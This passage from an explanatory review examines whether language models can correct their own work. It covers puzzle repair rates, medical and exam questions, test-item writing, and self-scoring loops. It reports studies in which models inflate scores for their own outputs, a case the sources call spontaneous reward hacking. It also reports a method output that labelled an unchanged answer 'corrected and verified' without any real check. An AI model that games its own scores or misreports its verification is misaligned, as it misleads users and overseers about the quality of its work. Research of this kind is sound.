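In June 2026, Stav and colleagues tested five newer models from four developers: DeepSeek V3.1, Mistral Large 2512, Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and a second Google model they label "Gemini Pro". The Gemini Pro results come from two models, because Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro Preview partway through the study and the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro for the remaining tests.

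Their clearest results came from satisfiability problems, which ask for values of true or false that make a whole list of conditions hold. Here is a tiny example with three variables:

- *x*1 is true or *x*2 is true
- *x*1 is false or *x*3 is true
- *x*2 is false or *x*3 is false

Suppose the model proposes that *x*1 is true and the other two variables are false. The first and third conditions hold, but the second fails because *x*1 is true and *x*3 is false. Checking the conditions reveals this error and suggests changing *x*3 to true, which satisfies all three conditions.

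A typical problem in the study had 19 variables and 40 conditions. It had 524,288 possible assignments of values, but checking one requires reading only 40 short lines. The researchers gave each model 234 solvable problems. The first prompt asked for an assignment. The second showed the model its assignment, told it to check the conditions one by one, and asked it to confirm or correct the solution. The rates in the table are calculated from the shares of repaired and damaged answers that Stav and colleagues report.

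| Model | Right at first | Right after revision | Repair rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2512 | 34.6% | 65.0% | 50% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 82.9% | 58% | under 1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 74% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% | 68% | under 1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 97.0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

All five gains were statistically significant. The low damage rates matter as much as the repairs because they let even a model that starts at 97% improve. The 2023 conclusion that models cannot correct their own reasoning no longer holds for these problems.

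It is less certain how much of the gain comes from looking at the draft again. Stav and colleagues kept hints about the solution out of the second prompt, but it contained a checking procedure that the first prompt lacked. They did not run the obvious control, suggested by the concept-writing experiment, of putting that procedure in the first prompt. The extra computation may also explain part of the gain.

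### What a check needs to know

The prompt contains everything needed to check a satisfiability solution. The model has to read each condition and apply a simple rule, and a wrong assignment always breaks at least one condition. The model can therefore detect an error even when it could not have found the solution in one attempt.

A chemical formula is different. In the ampicillin loop, nothing in the prompt contradicted the wrong formula, so the model could only compare the draft with the same memory that had produced it.

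Many scientific statements fall between these cases. Suppose a draft gives ampicillin's formula as C16H19N3O5S and its molar mass as 349.4 grams per mole. The atomic masses in that formula add up to about 365.4, so at least one of the two must be wrong. The model can find this conflict by arithmetic, but it can't work out from the arithmetic alone which one to change. The same goes for percentages that should add up to 100, or a sample size that differs between two paragraphs. This kind of check would also miss the wrong formula if the draft used it consistently and gave the mass that matched it.

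A model can make an error because it never learned a fact, or because it learned the fact but failed to use it. Repeating a popular falsehood is likely an error of the second kind, because the model's training text probably included both the falsehood and its correction. Criticism could then lead the model to give the correction, which may help explain the gains on TruthfulQA. A user usually can't tell which kind of error a model has made.

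### Gains by type of task

Stav and colleagues looked for the same pattern in BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of 23 difficult tasks, using the version of the loop with a separate critique. On questions with open answers, all five models improved significantly, by 1.4 to 11.7 points. On multiple-choice questions, DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite improved significantly, while the other three changed by little more than a point in either direction.

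GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each task from 1 to 100 on how easily someone could check an answer without outside information and on how much reasoning the task required. The last column shows the average change over the five models.

| Task | Content | Ease of checking | Reasoning | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra puzzles | Logic puzzles with many clues | 36 | 97 | +16.2 |
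| Time arithmetic | Calculations with dates and times | 66 | 60 | +12.7 |
| Object counting | Counting items in a description | 70 | 34 | +10.1 |
| Dyck languages | Matching brackets | 83 | 66 | +3.1 |
| Geometric shapes | Recognising shapes | 32 | 90 | −2.1 |
| SportQA | Questions about sport | 17 | 33 | −2.5 |
| Movie recommendation | Choosing suitable films | 8 | 12 | −4.3 |

Across all 23 tasks, the gain had a rank correlation of 0.65 with ease of checking and 0.54 with reasoning. A rank correlation is 1 when two lists have the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. Initial accuracy had almost no correlation with the gain (0.05), so these results don't simply reflect how much room there was to improve.

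Some tasks were clear exceptions. Zebra puzzles gained the most despite a low score for ease of checking, and Dyck languages gained little despite the highest score. The link was also much weaker for some models. The correlation between gains and ease of checking was 0.68 for Claude Haiku 4.5 but 0.13 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample this small. The scores for ease of checking are estimates, because both judges were language models.

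### Expert questions

The test that came closest to measuring specialist scientific knowledge was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. Stav and colleagues used 200 text-only multiple-choice questions from it and left out those for which a model returned no response. The table converts their percentages into numbers of questions. The percentages for Gemini 2.5 Pro fit a total of 161 questions.

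| Model | Questions | Right at first | Kept right | Made wrong | Made right | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2512 | 200 | 19 | 7 | 12 | 18 | 25 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 200 | 22 | 5 | 17 | 22 | 27 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 200 | 27 | 10 | 17 | 30 | 40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 200 | 33 | 16 | 17 | 31 | 47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 55 | 40 | 15 | 17 | 57 |

In percentages, the last row is 34.16% + 10.56 − 9.32 = 35.40%. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.24 points, or two questions, but the gain was not statistically significant. The significance test compares the 17 repaired answers with the 15 damaged ones, and a fair coin tossed 32 times would often split at least that unevenly. The total is also missing 39 questions, far more than the two gained.

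Only DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite improved significantly, and even they lost more than half of their initially correct answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 17 of its 22 initially correct answers, but its total still rose because it corrected one in eight of its 178 wrong ones.

The wording of the critique prompts may have contributed to these losses. The prompt for Humanity's Last Exam told the model to identify flaws, errors and incorrect assumptions. The one for BIG-Bench Extra Hard told it not to assume the answer was right or wrong, and gave it a set phrase for reporting no errors. The two collections differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the prompt.

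Claude Haiku 4.5 also revised too much in Codenames, a word game in which a player gives a one-word clue to several target words. It replaced its clue 98.7% of the time, and its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. Stav and colleagues suggest treating an unusually high revision rate as a sign of a problem with the prompt or the task. Users can measure this rate without knowing the right answers, so it is one of the few warning signs available in ordinary use.

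The study did not test long-form writing, summarisation or programming, so its results on puzzles may not apply to scientific prose, where some claims can be checked and others depend on facts the model may lack.

### A wider comparison of methods

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven self-correction methods in a benchmark called CorrectBench. Four of the methods used no outside information: RCI, the three-prompt loop that Huang and colleagues tested; Chain-of-Verification, in which the model writes questions about its draft, answers them separately and then revises; Self-Refine; and a version of Reflexion without the tools that its developers designed it to use.

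The table shows the accuracy of a plain first answer and the percentage-point change with each method. The figures are averages over nine models, from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-V3, on about 100 questions per collection.

| Method | HotpotQA | CommonSenseQA | GSM8K | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain first answer | 80.8% | 80.0% | 86.5% | 75.1% | 18.6% |
| RCI | −1.1 | −3.7 | +0.5 | −0.2 | +1.4 |
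| Chain-of-Verification | +2.3 | −1.4 | +5.8 | +4.2 | +18.9 |
| Self-Refine | +4.7 | +1.1 | +5.3 | +6.7 | +22.1 |
| Reflexion without tools | −11.2 | −16.1 | −18.8 | −10.1 | +0.7 |

Self-Refine gained 22 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, but this may not show that reconsidering can supply missing knowledge. The questions normally have four options, so guessing would score 25%, yet the first answers scored only 18.6%. A score below chance suggests a fault in the first prompt or in the marking, and most of the gain may come from recovering from that fault.

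The smaller gains are also uncertain, because the main results have no significance tests and some of them conflict. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, Reflexion without tools scored ten points below the plain answer in the main comparison but four points above it in a separate cost comparison on 150 questions.

Tie and colleagues measured repair and damage separately for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On HotpotQA, Chain-of-Verification repaired 52.1% of wrong answers and damaged 6.7% of right ones. Accuracy rose only from 88.3% to 88.5% because so few answers had been wrong to begin with. The high repair rate suggests that many of the errors involved facts the model could recall when asked differently.

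DeepSeek-V3, which Tie and colleagues class as a reasoning model, already had some of the highest first-answer scores. Further self-correction mostly made little difference to its results, though Chain-of-Verification lowered its MATH score by 12 points. They conclude that further self-correction helps such models only marginally and makes them take longer to answer.

One of their printed examples shows how a model can perform a check without testing its answer to the question. The question asked for the degree of a polynomial, and the correct answer was 4. Self-Refine instead reviewed an unrelated short program that added three parked cars to two more, apparently left over from examples in the prompt. It repeatedly judged the program correct, which it was, and gave 5 as the answer.

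In the other, the model had to work out how much one customer should add towards a cake priced at six euros. Chain-of-Verification produced the question of whether the cake cost six euros. The model answered this without seeing the original problem, so it replied that it could not verify the price. The final text then presented the unchanged answer as "corrected and verified". The answer was right, but this check had not contributed to it.

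### Medical questions

Zhan, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?*, tested GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on three sets of multiple-choice questions. MedQA comes from United States medical licensing exams, HeadQA from Spanish specialist exams, and PubMedQA from the abstracts of biomedical papers.

The model first reasoned step by step and chose an answer. The researchers then prompted it to act as a critical reviewer and check the reasoning for factual errors and logical flaws. If the model approved the reasoning, the process ended. Otherwise it wrote new reasoning and a new answer, for up to ten rounds. If it never approved the reasoning, the researchers used its most common answer.

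| Question set | Questions | GPT-4o, before and after | GPT-4o-mini, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 87.8% → 88.8% | 74.8% → 76.0% |
| HeadQA | 244 | 91.4% → 90.6% | 79.1% → 79.1% |
| PubMedQA | 500 | 70.8% → 69.0% | 71.6% → 69.6% |

The changes are small in both directions. GPT-4o got two fewer questions right on HeadQA and about 13 more right, out of 1,273, on MedQA. Zhan and colleagues did not report whether the differences were statistically significant.

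Zhan and colleagues also tracked accuracy after each reflection step, and it usually settled within a few steps. GPT-4o's accuracy stayed nearly level on the two exam sets, while GPT-4o-mini's went up and down on MedQA. Both models' accuracy was almost flat on PubMedQA, so further rounds rarely changed an answer. Zhan and colleagues suggest that rereading its own reasoning sometimes lets a model notice a symptom or assumption it overlooked in an exam case, but does little to correct a misreading of research evidence. They did not test this explanation separately.

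GPT-4o approved its first answer in more than 85% of cases on every set, so most questions never went to a second round. On PubMedQA, only 70.8% of its first answers were right. Even if it approved all of those at the first review, it must also have approved at least 71 of its 146 wrong answers, or about 49%.

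## Writing test items: revisions that repeat the same fault

Exam questions and school mathematics problems are closed-ended tasks, which usually have one right answer, so a marker can tell at once whether an attempt succeeded. Much scientific writing is open-ended. An abstract or a questionnaire can be good in many ways, but it has to follow several rules at once, and far more drafts look acceptable than actually are. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, argue that clear signals of right and wrong make reflection look more effective on closed-ended tasks than it is. They had eight models write questions for a psychological test, explain why some of the questions had failed, and try again.

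### What makes a question valid

The models wrote items for the Cognitive Reflection Test, which psychologists use to measure whether people question a tempting first answer. In its best-known item, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs *x*, the bat costs *x* + 1.00, so 2*x* + 1.00 = 1.10 and the ball costs 5 cents.

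Each model had to produce four such questions per session. In half of the sessions it had to invent them, and in the other half it had to find existing trick questions from outside the test. A valid question had to meet four rules:

- It has a tempting wrong answer and a single right answer.
- It neither copies nor lightly rewrites a published question from the test. An invented question also must not be a familiar riddle.
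- Its wording is clear, and there is a logical account of why the wrong answer tempts people.
- It needs only simple mathematics. Judges gave up to two points each for arithmetic and algebra and one for spatial reasoning, and a total of three or more meant failure.

Three models (GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro) judged every question separately, using a list of published test questions. A question failed if any one of them objected, which is a strict standard. If each judge independently rejected 10% of sound questions by mistake, 27% of sound questions would fail.

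### Four ways to try again

After the judges had marked the four questions, the model explained what was wrong with the rejected ones and wrote itself advice in three forms: an explanation, a list of keywords and step-by-step instructions. It then wrote replacements using each form separately, with the advice placed before the original task. In a fourth attempt, the plain retry, it replaced the failed questions without any advice.

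The experiment follows the design and scoring that Renze and Guven used for multiple-choice questions. The judges' verdicts work like oracle labels, and the model replaces only the failed questions, so the pass rate cannot fall. A user without such judges would have to rely on the model to find the bad questions and leave the good ones unchanged.

### How much of the gain was chance

Only 59 of the 256 first-attempt questions were valid, fewer than one per session on average. After reflection, the pass rate averaged 0.441 across the four kinds of retry, up from 0.230. The increase was highly statistically significant, but that means little because the score could only stay level or rise.

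Weatherhead and colleagues conclude that the gains came largely from having another chance to produce a valid question. Their figures allow a rough test of this. The middle column shows what the pass rate would be if a replacement were exactly as likely to be valid as a first attempt at the same task.

| Task | First attempt | Expected from a second draw | Measured after reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
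| Inventing questions | 17.2% | 31.4% | 28.1% |
| Finding questions | 28.9% | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Both | 23.0% | 40.4% | 44.1% |

A second draw alone would account for more than four-fifths of the overall gain. It would account for all of the gain on invented questions, where the models repaired about 13% of their failures and 17% of their first attempts had been valid. On found questions, they repaired about 44% of their failures, well above the 29% of first attempts that had been valid, so chance explains that result less easily. This may be because there are only so many well-known riddles, and a verdict that rules out some of them narrows the search.

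The comparison is only approximate. Some models and prompts probably produced more failures than others, so the average replacement may have had a lower chance of success than the average first attempt. The published figures for the effect of the task are also inconsistent. The averages imply that the gain was 0.204 larger for found questions, but the difference is 0.096 in the paper's statistical model. With the smaller difference, the repair rates would be about 20% and 37%, so revision would do slightly better than a second draw for invented questions and less well than the table suggests for found questions.

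Weatherhead and colleagues also point out that sessions with more failed questions tended to improve more, which they take as a sign of chance. But any method that repairs a steady share of failures would produce this pattern, even one that diagnoses each fault correctly, because a session with four failures has more to gain than a session with one.

### The same fault again

The researchers assigned a failure category to 120 of the 197 invalid first attempts. In 97 of those 120 cases (81%), the revision failed in the same category. The share was 85% for invented questions and 75% for found ones. Invented questions mostly failed because they were variations on published test questions or needed too much mathematics. Found questions mostly failed because they were already in the test or closely resembled a question in it.

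A count of every replacement gives a fuller picture. With four retries for each of 197 failed questions, there were 788 replacements.

| Outcome | Replacements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 221 | 28% |
| Invalid, in a category seen before | 484 | 61% |
| Invalid, in a new category | 83 | 11% |

Among the 567 invalid replacements, 85.4% repeated an earlier category. But a few categories covered most failures, so many repeats would occur even if the two attempts were unrelated. If 85% of all failures were of one kind, for example, two unrelated failures would match at least 72% of the time. Weatherhead and colleagues estimated this effect by shuffling the categories among the failed replacements for each task and kind of retry. The shuffled data had a repeat rate of 74.7%, about 11 points below the observed rate.

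Those 11 points are unlikely to be a fluke, but they don't show that reflecting on a fault makes it more likely to return. The shuffling mixed the results of all eight models. If one model tends to write overcomplicated questions and another tends to copy, each will repeat its own fault more often than the mixture predicts, even when every attempt is independent. The plain retry, which involved no advice, also had the highest repeat rate, at 88.8%, compared with 83.6% to 84.7% for the other three, though the differences between the four were not statistically reliable. The repeats do show that the advice seldom removed the fault it targeted.

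In one session, o4-mini had to find trick questions that were not in the test. It chose a riddle about lily pads, which *Measuring cognitive reflection without maths* gives as one of the original three questions. A patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and takes 48 days to cover a lake, and the solver must say how long it took to cover half. The tempting answer is 24 days, but the right one is 47. In its working, o4-mini mentioned the rule against copying from the test, then wrongly described the riddle as widely shared and not part of the test. After the judges rejected the riddle, o4-mini submitted it again with the same justification.

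According to Weatherhead and colleagues, models can list the original test questions when asked. Unlike the wrong ampicillin formula, this error was therefore probably a failure to apply information the model could recall. Telling the model to check its draft against a written list might have worked better than telling it to be original.

Knowing that an attempt failed is also much easier than knowing why. *BenchTrace* (2026) tested GPT-4.1, one of the eight models here, and Qwen3-32B on records of AI agents doing tasks in six environments. The two models misjudged whether a failure had occurred in only 6% of cases, but each correctly detected, located and diagnosed a failure in fewer than 30%.

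### Advice compared with a plain retry

If diagnosis helps, a retry with advice should repair more failures than a plain retry. The table shows the two experiments that made this comparison. The figures for test questions are calculated from the number of replacements that failed under each kind of retry, and the figures for multiple choice come from GPT-4's results on 1,000 questions in Renze and Guven's study.

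| Kind of retry | Test questions repaired, of 197 | Multiple-choice answers repaired, of 214 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain retry | 54 (27%) | 41 (19%) |
| Keywords | 51 (26%) | 46 (21%) |
| Instructions | 47 (24%) | 63 (29%) |
| Explanation | 69 (35%) | 90 (42%) |

Explanations worked best in both. For test questions, they fixed 15 more failures than the plain retry over 64 sessions, or about one extra question every four sessions. The advantage was statistically significant when Weatherhead and colleagues pooled the models, but not in six of the eight models taken separately. Keywords and instructions did no better than the plain retry.

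Weatherhead and colleagues attribute the contrast to the type of task. They suggest that an outside signal narrows the possible answers to a closed-ended question, and that reflection can use this signal. A simpler explanation is that the advice on the multiple-choice questions hinted at the answers. GPT-4 had seen the correct answers when it wrote that advice, and blanking them out left indirect hints. The test writers could not get such hints because their task had no correct answer. The two experiments differ in both the type of task and how much the advice revealed about the answer, so they cannot separate these causes.

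Even the plain retry tells the model that it failed. A stricter control would ask for new questions without mentioning the old ones, and two studies from July 2026 ran this kind of control on other tasks. One of these, *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026), compared models that reconsidered an answer with models that answered again from scratch. Across five models and three tasks, reconsidering was significantly better in only one of 15 comparisons and significantly worse in six. When told that an answer to a four-option question was wrong, the models corrected between 17% and 41% of their errors, while guessing among the other three options would correct 33%. Human annotators who reconsidered answers to the same questions raised their average accuracy from 83% to 88%, so improvement was possible without new information.

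Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, measured how much a failed draft influences the next one. Small models wrote short programs, and after a failure they tried again either from scratch or after seeing their failed program. Models that saw it produced a nearly identical program in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% for those that started from scratch. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 74.9% of the tasks within eight retries when it started from scratch and 68.8% when it saw its failures. Also showing it the test results or asking it for a written diagnosis did not raise the 68.8%. At 7 billion parameters the difference had largely disappeared, so the disadvantage may not apply to the much larger models that wrote the test questions.

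### Model judges and human readers

All pass rates for test questions depend on the judges. Two graduate students checked a fifth of the questions and settled their disagreements by discussion. Their final labels agreed with the judges' labels at a Cohen's kappa of 0.54, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If chance alone would produce 60% agreement, a kappa of 0.54 corresponds to about 82%. Before the discussion, the students had agreed with each other about as well (0.55), so the rules left room for dispute.

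Random mistakes by the judges would tend to hide repeated faults, because the same fault would be put in different categories. Consistent mistakes would make faults seem to repeat when they didn't. For example, a judge that classifies every question about prices as a copy of the bat-and-ball problem will report that fault again even after a good revision. The three judges were also among the eight models writing questions, so they may have favored their own. The first-attempt scores show no clear sign of this. Two of the judges, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, shared the highest pass rate (28%), but the third, GPT-4.1, had the second lowest (19%).

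The sample is too small to rank the models. Each wrote 32 first-attempt questions, so a pass rate of 28% has a margin of error of about 16 points. Weatherhead and colleagues found no advantage for reasoning models, and reported a smaller average gain for them (0.036) than for the others (0.111). Neither figure matches their results for individual models, which give an average gain of about 0.216 for both groups. Those results still show no advantage for reasoning models, but they also show no disadvantage.

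The experiment also never tried the questions on the people they were meant for, and a trick question works only if people fall for it. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro did run this kind of check on emotional intelligence tests. They gave original questions and questions written by ChatGPT-4 to 467 participants across five studies, and found the two sets equally difficult overall. This suggests that a model can write usable test questions, though it doesn't show that reflection improves them.

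A revision can also improve the wording of a question while changing what it tests. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) describes a pilot by Firoozi and colleagues in which GPT-4o revised 20 economics questions using rule checks. Experts found 17 of the revised questions free of flaws, but only 14 still covered the intended content. In another study in the same review, four of its authors preferred the revised questions, while ten outside raters saw no significant overall difference.

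### Newer models

Developers have since replaced all eight models, and no direct repeat of the experiment on models from 2026 appears to have been published. In the most similar later study of test questions, *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 9,074 questions for school English. After each draft, the model had to act as a hostile reviewer and carry out specific checks, such as putting every listed answer into the blank to see whether it fitted. An automated judge passed 97.8% of the questions, a far higher rate than in the earlier experiment. The system also supplied examples of rejected questions and rules drawn from earlier failures, so this figure does not isolate the effect of the review stage.

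It also depends heavily on the judge. Chen and colleagues had three other models assess a sample, and the models' agreement with the original judge had a kappa of only about 0.13 after adjustment for how rarely questions failed. The judges disagreed most about fill-in-the-blank questions, for which the writer must list every acceptable answer. The original judge accepted 96% of these in the sample, GPT-5.1 87% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 67%. All four judges accepted 96% to 100% of multiple-choice questions, for which the writer sets the options.

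Adding rules to the prompt did not solve the problem. In an audit of questions written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, stricter rules reduced the number that accepted wrong answers from eight to three, but the number that left out right answers rose from two to four. This is weak evidence, since each round had only 10 to 12 failed questions, but it suggests that even when a revision removes the fault it targets instead of repeating it, it can introduce the opposite one.

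Models from 2026 can benefit from reflection when the feedback identifies exactly what is wrong. In *DecompGym*, Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs that solve planning problems, such as cutting stock material with little waste, by a prescribed method. After a failed first attempt, a model either started again or first diagnosed its failure using the program's output and any written objection from a judge. From the same 119 failures, one retry succeeded 94 times with reflection and 67 times without it. The next attempt with reflection succeeded in 41 of 44 cases when the judge had objected to the method, but in 25 of 64 when the feedback was only that the solution was not good enough.

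Much of this advantage came from one fault in Claude Sonnet 5, which often labelled a solution as the best possible without proving it. On one problem, it did so in all ten attempts when it started again each time, but corrected the fault on its second attempt after reading the judge's objection. If these unproven claims had counted as acceptable, reflection's lead after one retry would have shrunk from 27 problems to 8. The retries with reflection also included the earlier program, so the experiment cannot show how much of the remaining lead came from the diagnosis.

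## When a model's score for its own text rises and the text does not improve

Many self-checking loops score the draft in every round and keep the version with the highest score. If the same model writes and scores the text, the score can rise without the text improving. A fact the model lacks when writing the draft is also unavailable when it checks the draft, as in the ampicillin loop. A confidently worded draft can also make the model more likely to approve it.

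In this made-up example, a model revises a sentence about aspirin three times and gives each version a score out of 10.

| Round | Criticism | Sentence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | None | "Aspirin inhibits cyclooxygenase reversibly." | 6 |
| 1 | Explain why this matters | "Aspirin inhibits cyclooxygenase reversibly, so platelets soon recover." | 7 |
| 2 | "Soon" is vague | "Aspirin inhibits cyclooxygenase reversibly, so platelets recover within a day." | 8 |
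| 3 | Compare it with a related drug | "Like ibuprofen, aspirin inhibits cyclooxygenase reversibly, so platelets recover within a day." | 9 |

Aspirin permanently disables cyclooxygenase, an enzyme that helps platelets (the cell fragments that start blood clots) clump together. Platelets cannot replace the enzyme, so the effect lasts for the rest of their lives, about 7 to 10 days. Ibuprofen acts reversibly, which makes the last version sound even more plausible. All three criticisms were reasonable, but the model could make them without knowing how aspirin works. The revisions turned a vague error into a precise one that could mislead someone planning surgery.

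### Ten rounds of translation

*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) measured this kind of inflation. It defined self-bias as a model's average score for its own outputs minus their true quality. Six models translated 100 sentences from each of four languages into English, then marked and revised their own translations for ten rounds. A perfect translation scored 0. A translation lost one point for each minor error and five for each major error, and the lowest possible score was −25.

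Xu and colleagues mostly estimated true quality with a program that compared each translation with a reference translation. As a check, a graduate student scored 50 of each of three models' translations from Yoruba, before and after the ten rounds.

| Model | Self-bias before revision | Self-bias after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |

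The student's scores showed no measurable improvement in the translations, so the gap grew because the models gave their own work higher scores. One sentence was about 4-month-old mice that were no longer diabetic. GPT-4 first translated it as being about four rats without diabetes that had developed diabetes, and both GPT-4 and the human rater gave this −11. Two revisions later, the translation read "Presently, we have four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes". The human score was still −11, but GPT-4 now gave it a perfect 0.

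Some of this growth comes from the design of the loop, which accepted a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version, so the model's score could never fall. Even if the model's scoring errors were purely random, its scores would drift upwards, because the loop would keep the versions the model happened to overrate. Another of their experiments fits this explanation. When Llama 2 7B picked the best of 32 translations by its own score, its self-bias was 20.9, compared with 8.75 when it scored only one. Anyone who keeps the highest-scoring draft likewise risks choosing one that the model overrated.

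The loop did raise automatic scores for fluency and understandability. Accuracy improved when the feedback came from a separate program with access to the reference translation. The program gave GPT-4 the location and severity of the errors but not the corrections, and the human score for the sentence about mice rose from −11 to −1 in two revisions. GPT-4 could evidently write a much better translation once the program had located the errors, but a user without a reference translation can't get this feedback.

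### Essays scored by their own author

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, ran a similar loop on 23 human-written college application essays. The same model scored the essays and revised each one five times. Three human annotators rated each version with the rubric the model used, and no annotator saw two versions of the same essay.

With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores climbed well above the human ratings, which fell in the last round. Both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. For ideas, detail and style, the human ratings levelled off after one round or declined. GPT-4 also overrated its essays, but by less, and human ratings of its later versions rose.

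Pan and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 score each essay without the preceding conversation. Those scores stayed close to the human ratings, which suggests that sharing the conversation caused much of the inflation. The gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings was also no longer statistically significant when the judge and author saw different numbers of earlier rounds, but a modest gap could easily go undetected in a sample of 23 essays.

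Developers replaced the models in both studies long ago. A later test, *RefineBench* (2025), used checklists to assess answers before and after four rounds of self-revision. On the stricter of its two measures, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 29.5% to 31.3% and Claude Opus 4.1 from 18.7% to 20.8%, while the older GPT-4o fell from 8.3% to 6.9%. These figures don't include the models' scores for their own answers, but any rise in those scores would have reflected little or no real improvement.

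### The self-correction blind spot

A model may also miss an error in its own text that it would correct in someone else's. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by placing the same mistake, such as 1 + 1 = 3, either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, and letting the model continue. The measure compares how often it went on to reach the right answer:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error / accuracy after the user's error)

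A model that corrects 80% of the errors in a user's message but 28% of the same errors in its own text has a blind spot of 65%, which is the relative drop between the two rates. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The models could correct the same mistakes in the user's message, so missing knowledge cannot explain the difference.

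Tsui traced the blind spot to training examples, most of which lacked words such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Reasoning models, whose training includes many corrections, had little or no blind spot.

The experiment measured whether models correct themselves unprompted, whereas a self-checking loop asks for a check. Most of the errors were also planted. When Tsui presented the models' own mistakes as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a minimum for the share they knew how to correct. They may have missed the rest because they lacked the knowledge or because they had it and still failed to use it.

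In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models, including GPT-5, to rate the correctness of program changes, either in a new conversation or directly after the model had written them. Ratings were higher in the original conversation, especially for faulty changes. In a new conversation, a working change had a 99% chance of getting a higher rating than a faulty one. The chance dropped to 92% when the model gave the rating in its next turn and to 89% when it did so in the same reply. Simply telling a model that it had written the code made little difference, and more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias.

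It is less clear whether models prefer their own writing to other models' writing. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested models that handle images as well as text, every judge favoured its own outputs. But *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), a reanalysis of earlier experiments, found a general preference for model-written text and no detectable extra preference for a model's own.

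### Answering again without the draft

Hiding the draft from the model can help separate the two causes of failure. If the draft is influencing the model's judgment, a new answer written without seeing it should often differ from the earlier mistake. If the model lacks the necessary knowledge, it will tend to repeat the mistake.

On school mathematics, a model's mistakes in checking answers came mainly from relying on the proposed answer. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) found that a small model that could solve about 93% of the problems by itself accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, even when told to work out the solution before judging. It accepted 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the proposed one.

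On medical images, hiding the draft helped much less. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on questions about scans and other images. The models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers on average. When they answered again without seeing the first answer, they repeated the error or made a compatible one in 79.0% of cases. Over five rounds of feedback, they corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, and ended up wrongly approving 66.9% to 96.0% of them.

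Jin and colleagues also had every model judge the others' mistakes. After they adjusted for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of a checker accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when it had produced the answer itself. A checker that accepts half of other models' errors would accept 70% to 90% of its own.

Zhou's analysis explains why the two results differ. A checker that commits to its own answer and approves only an exact match accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. Its false acceptance rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those questions. This guarantee is strong for problems the model can solve but weak for facts it doesn't know.

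*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) shows both outcomes with newer models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 96 versions of a program in each run, and a search kept the ones that scored best on visible tests and with Claude Opus 4.8 as judge. Hidden tests measured whether the programs worked.

One task was to merge overlapping number ranges. In the two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests. The average score rose to about 0.97 while the share of hidden tests passed fell to 0.667. The judge quoted the faulty line as a reason for a perfect score. When Opus 4.8 had to write its own solution before scoring, no program scored high but failed the hidden tests. A second task was to read durations, such as hours and minutes, from text. There the judge's own solution was wrong, and this method raised the number of overrated programs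 from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75.

The study covered only four small tasks, and two of them showed no inflation under any method. The success on number ranges may also have been partly luck, since Opus 4.8 solved that task in only one of three separate attempts. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, solved it all three times and was a much better judge of it.

A narrower question can sometimes help where a complete second answer doesn't. Jin and colleagues had the model identify a visual detail that would distinguish its answer from an alternative, then examine that detail without seeing either answer. This caught 23.9% of false acceptances but also rejected 12.1% of correctly accepted answers. For the aspirin sentence, the equivalent would be to ask the model how long platelets take to recover, without showing it the draft. This would expose the error if the model answered "7 to 10 days", but not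 if it repeated "within a day".

### A new conversation or a second model

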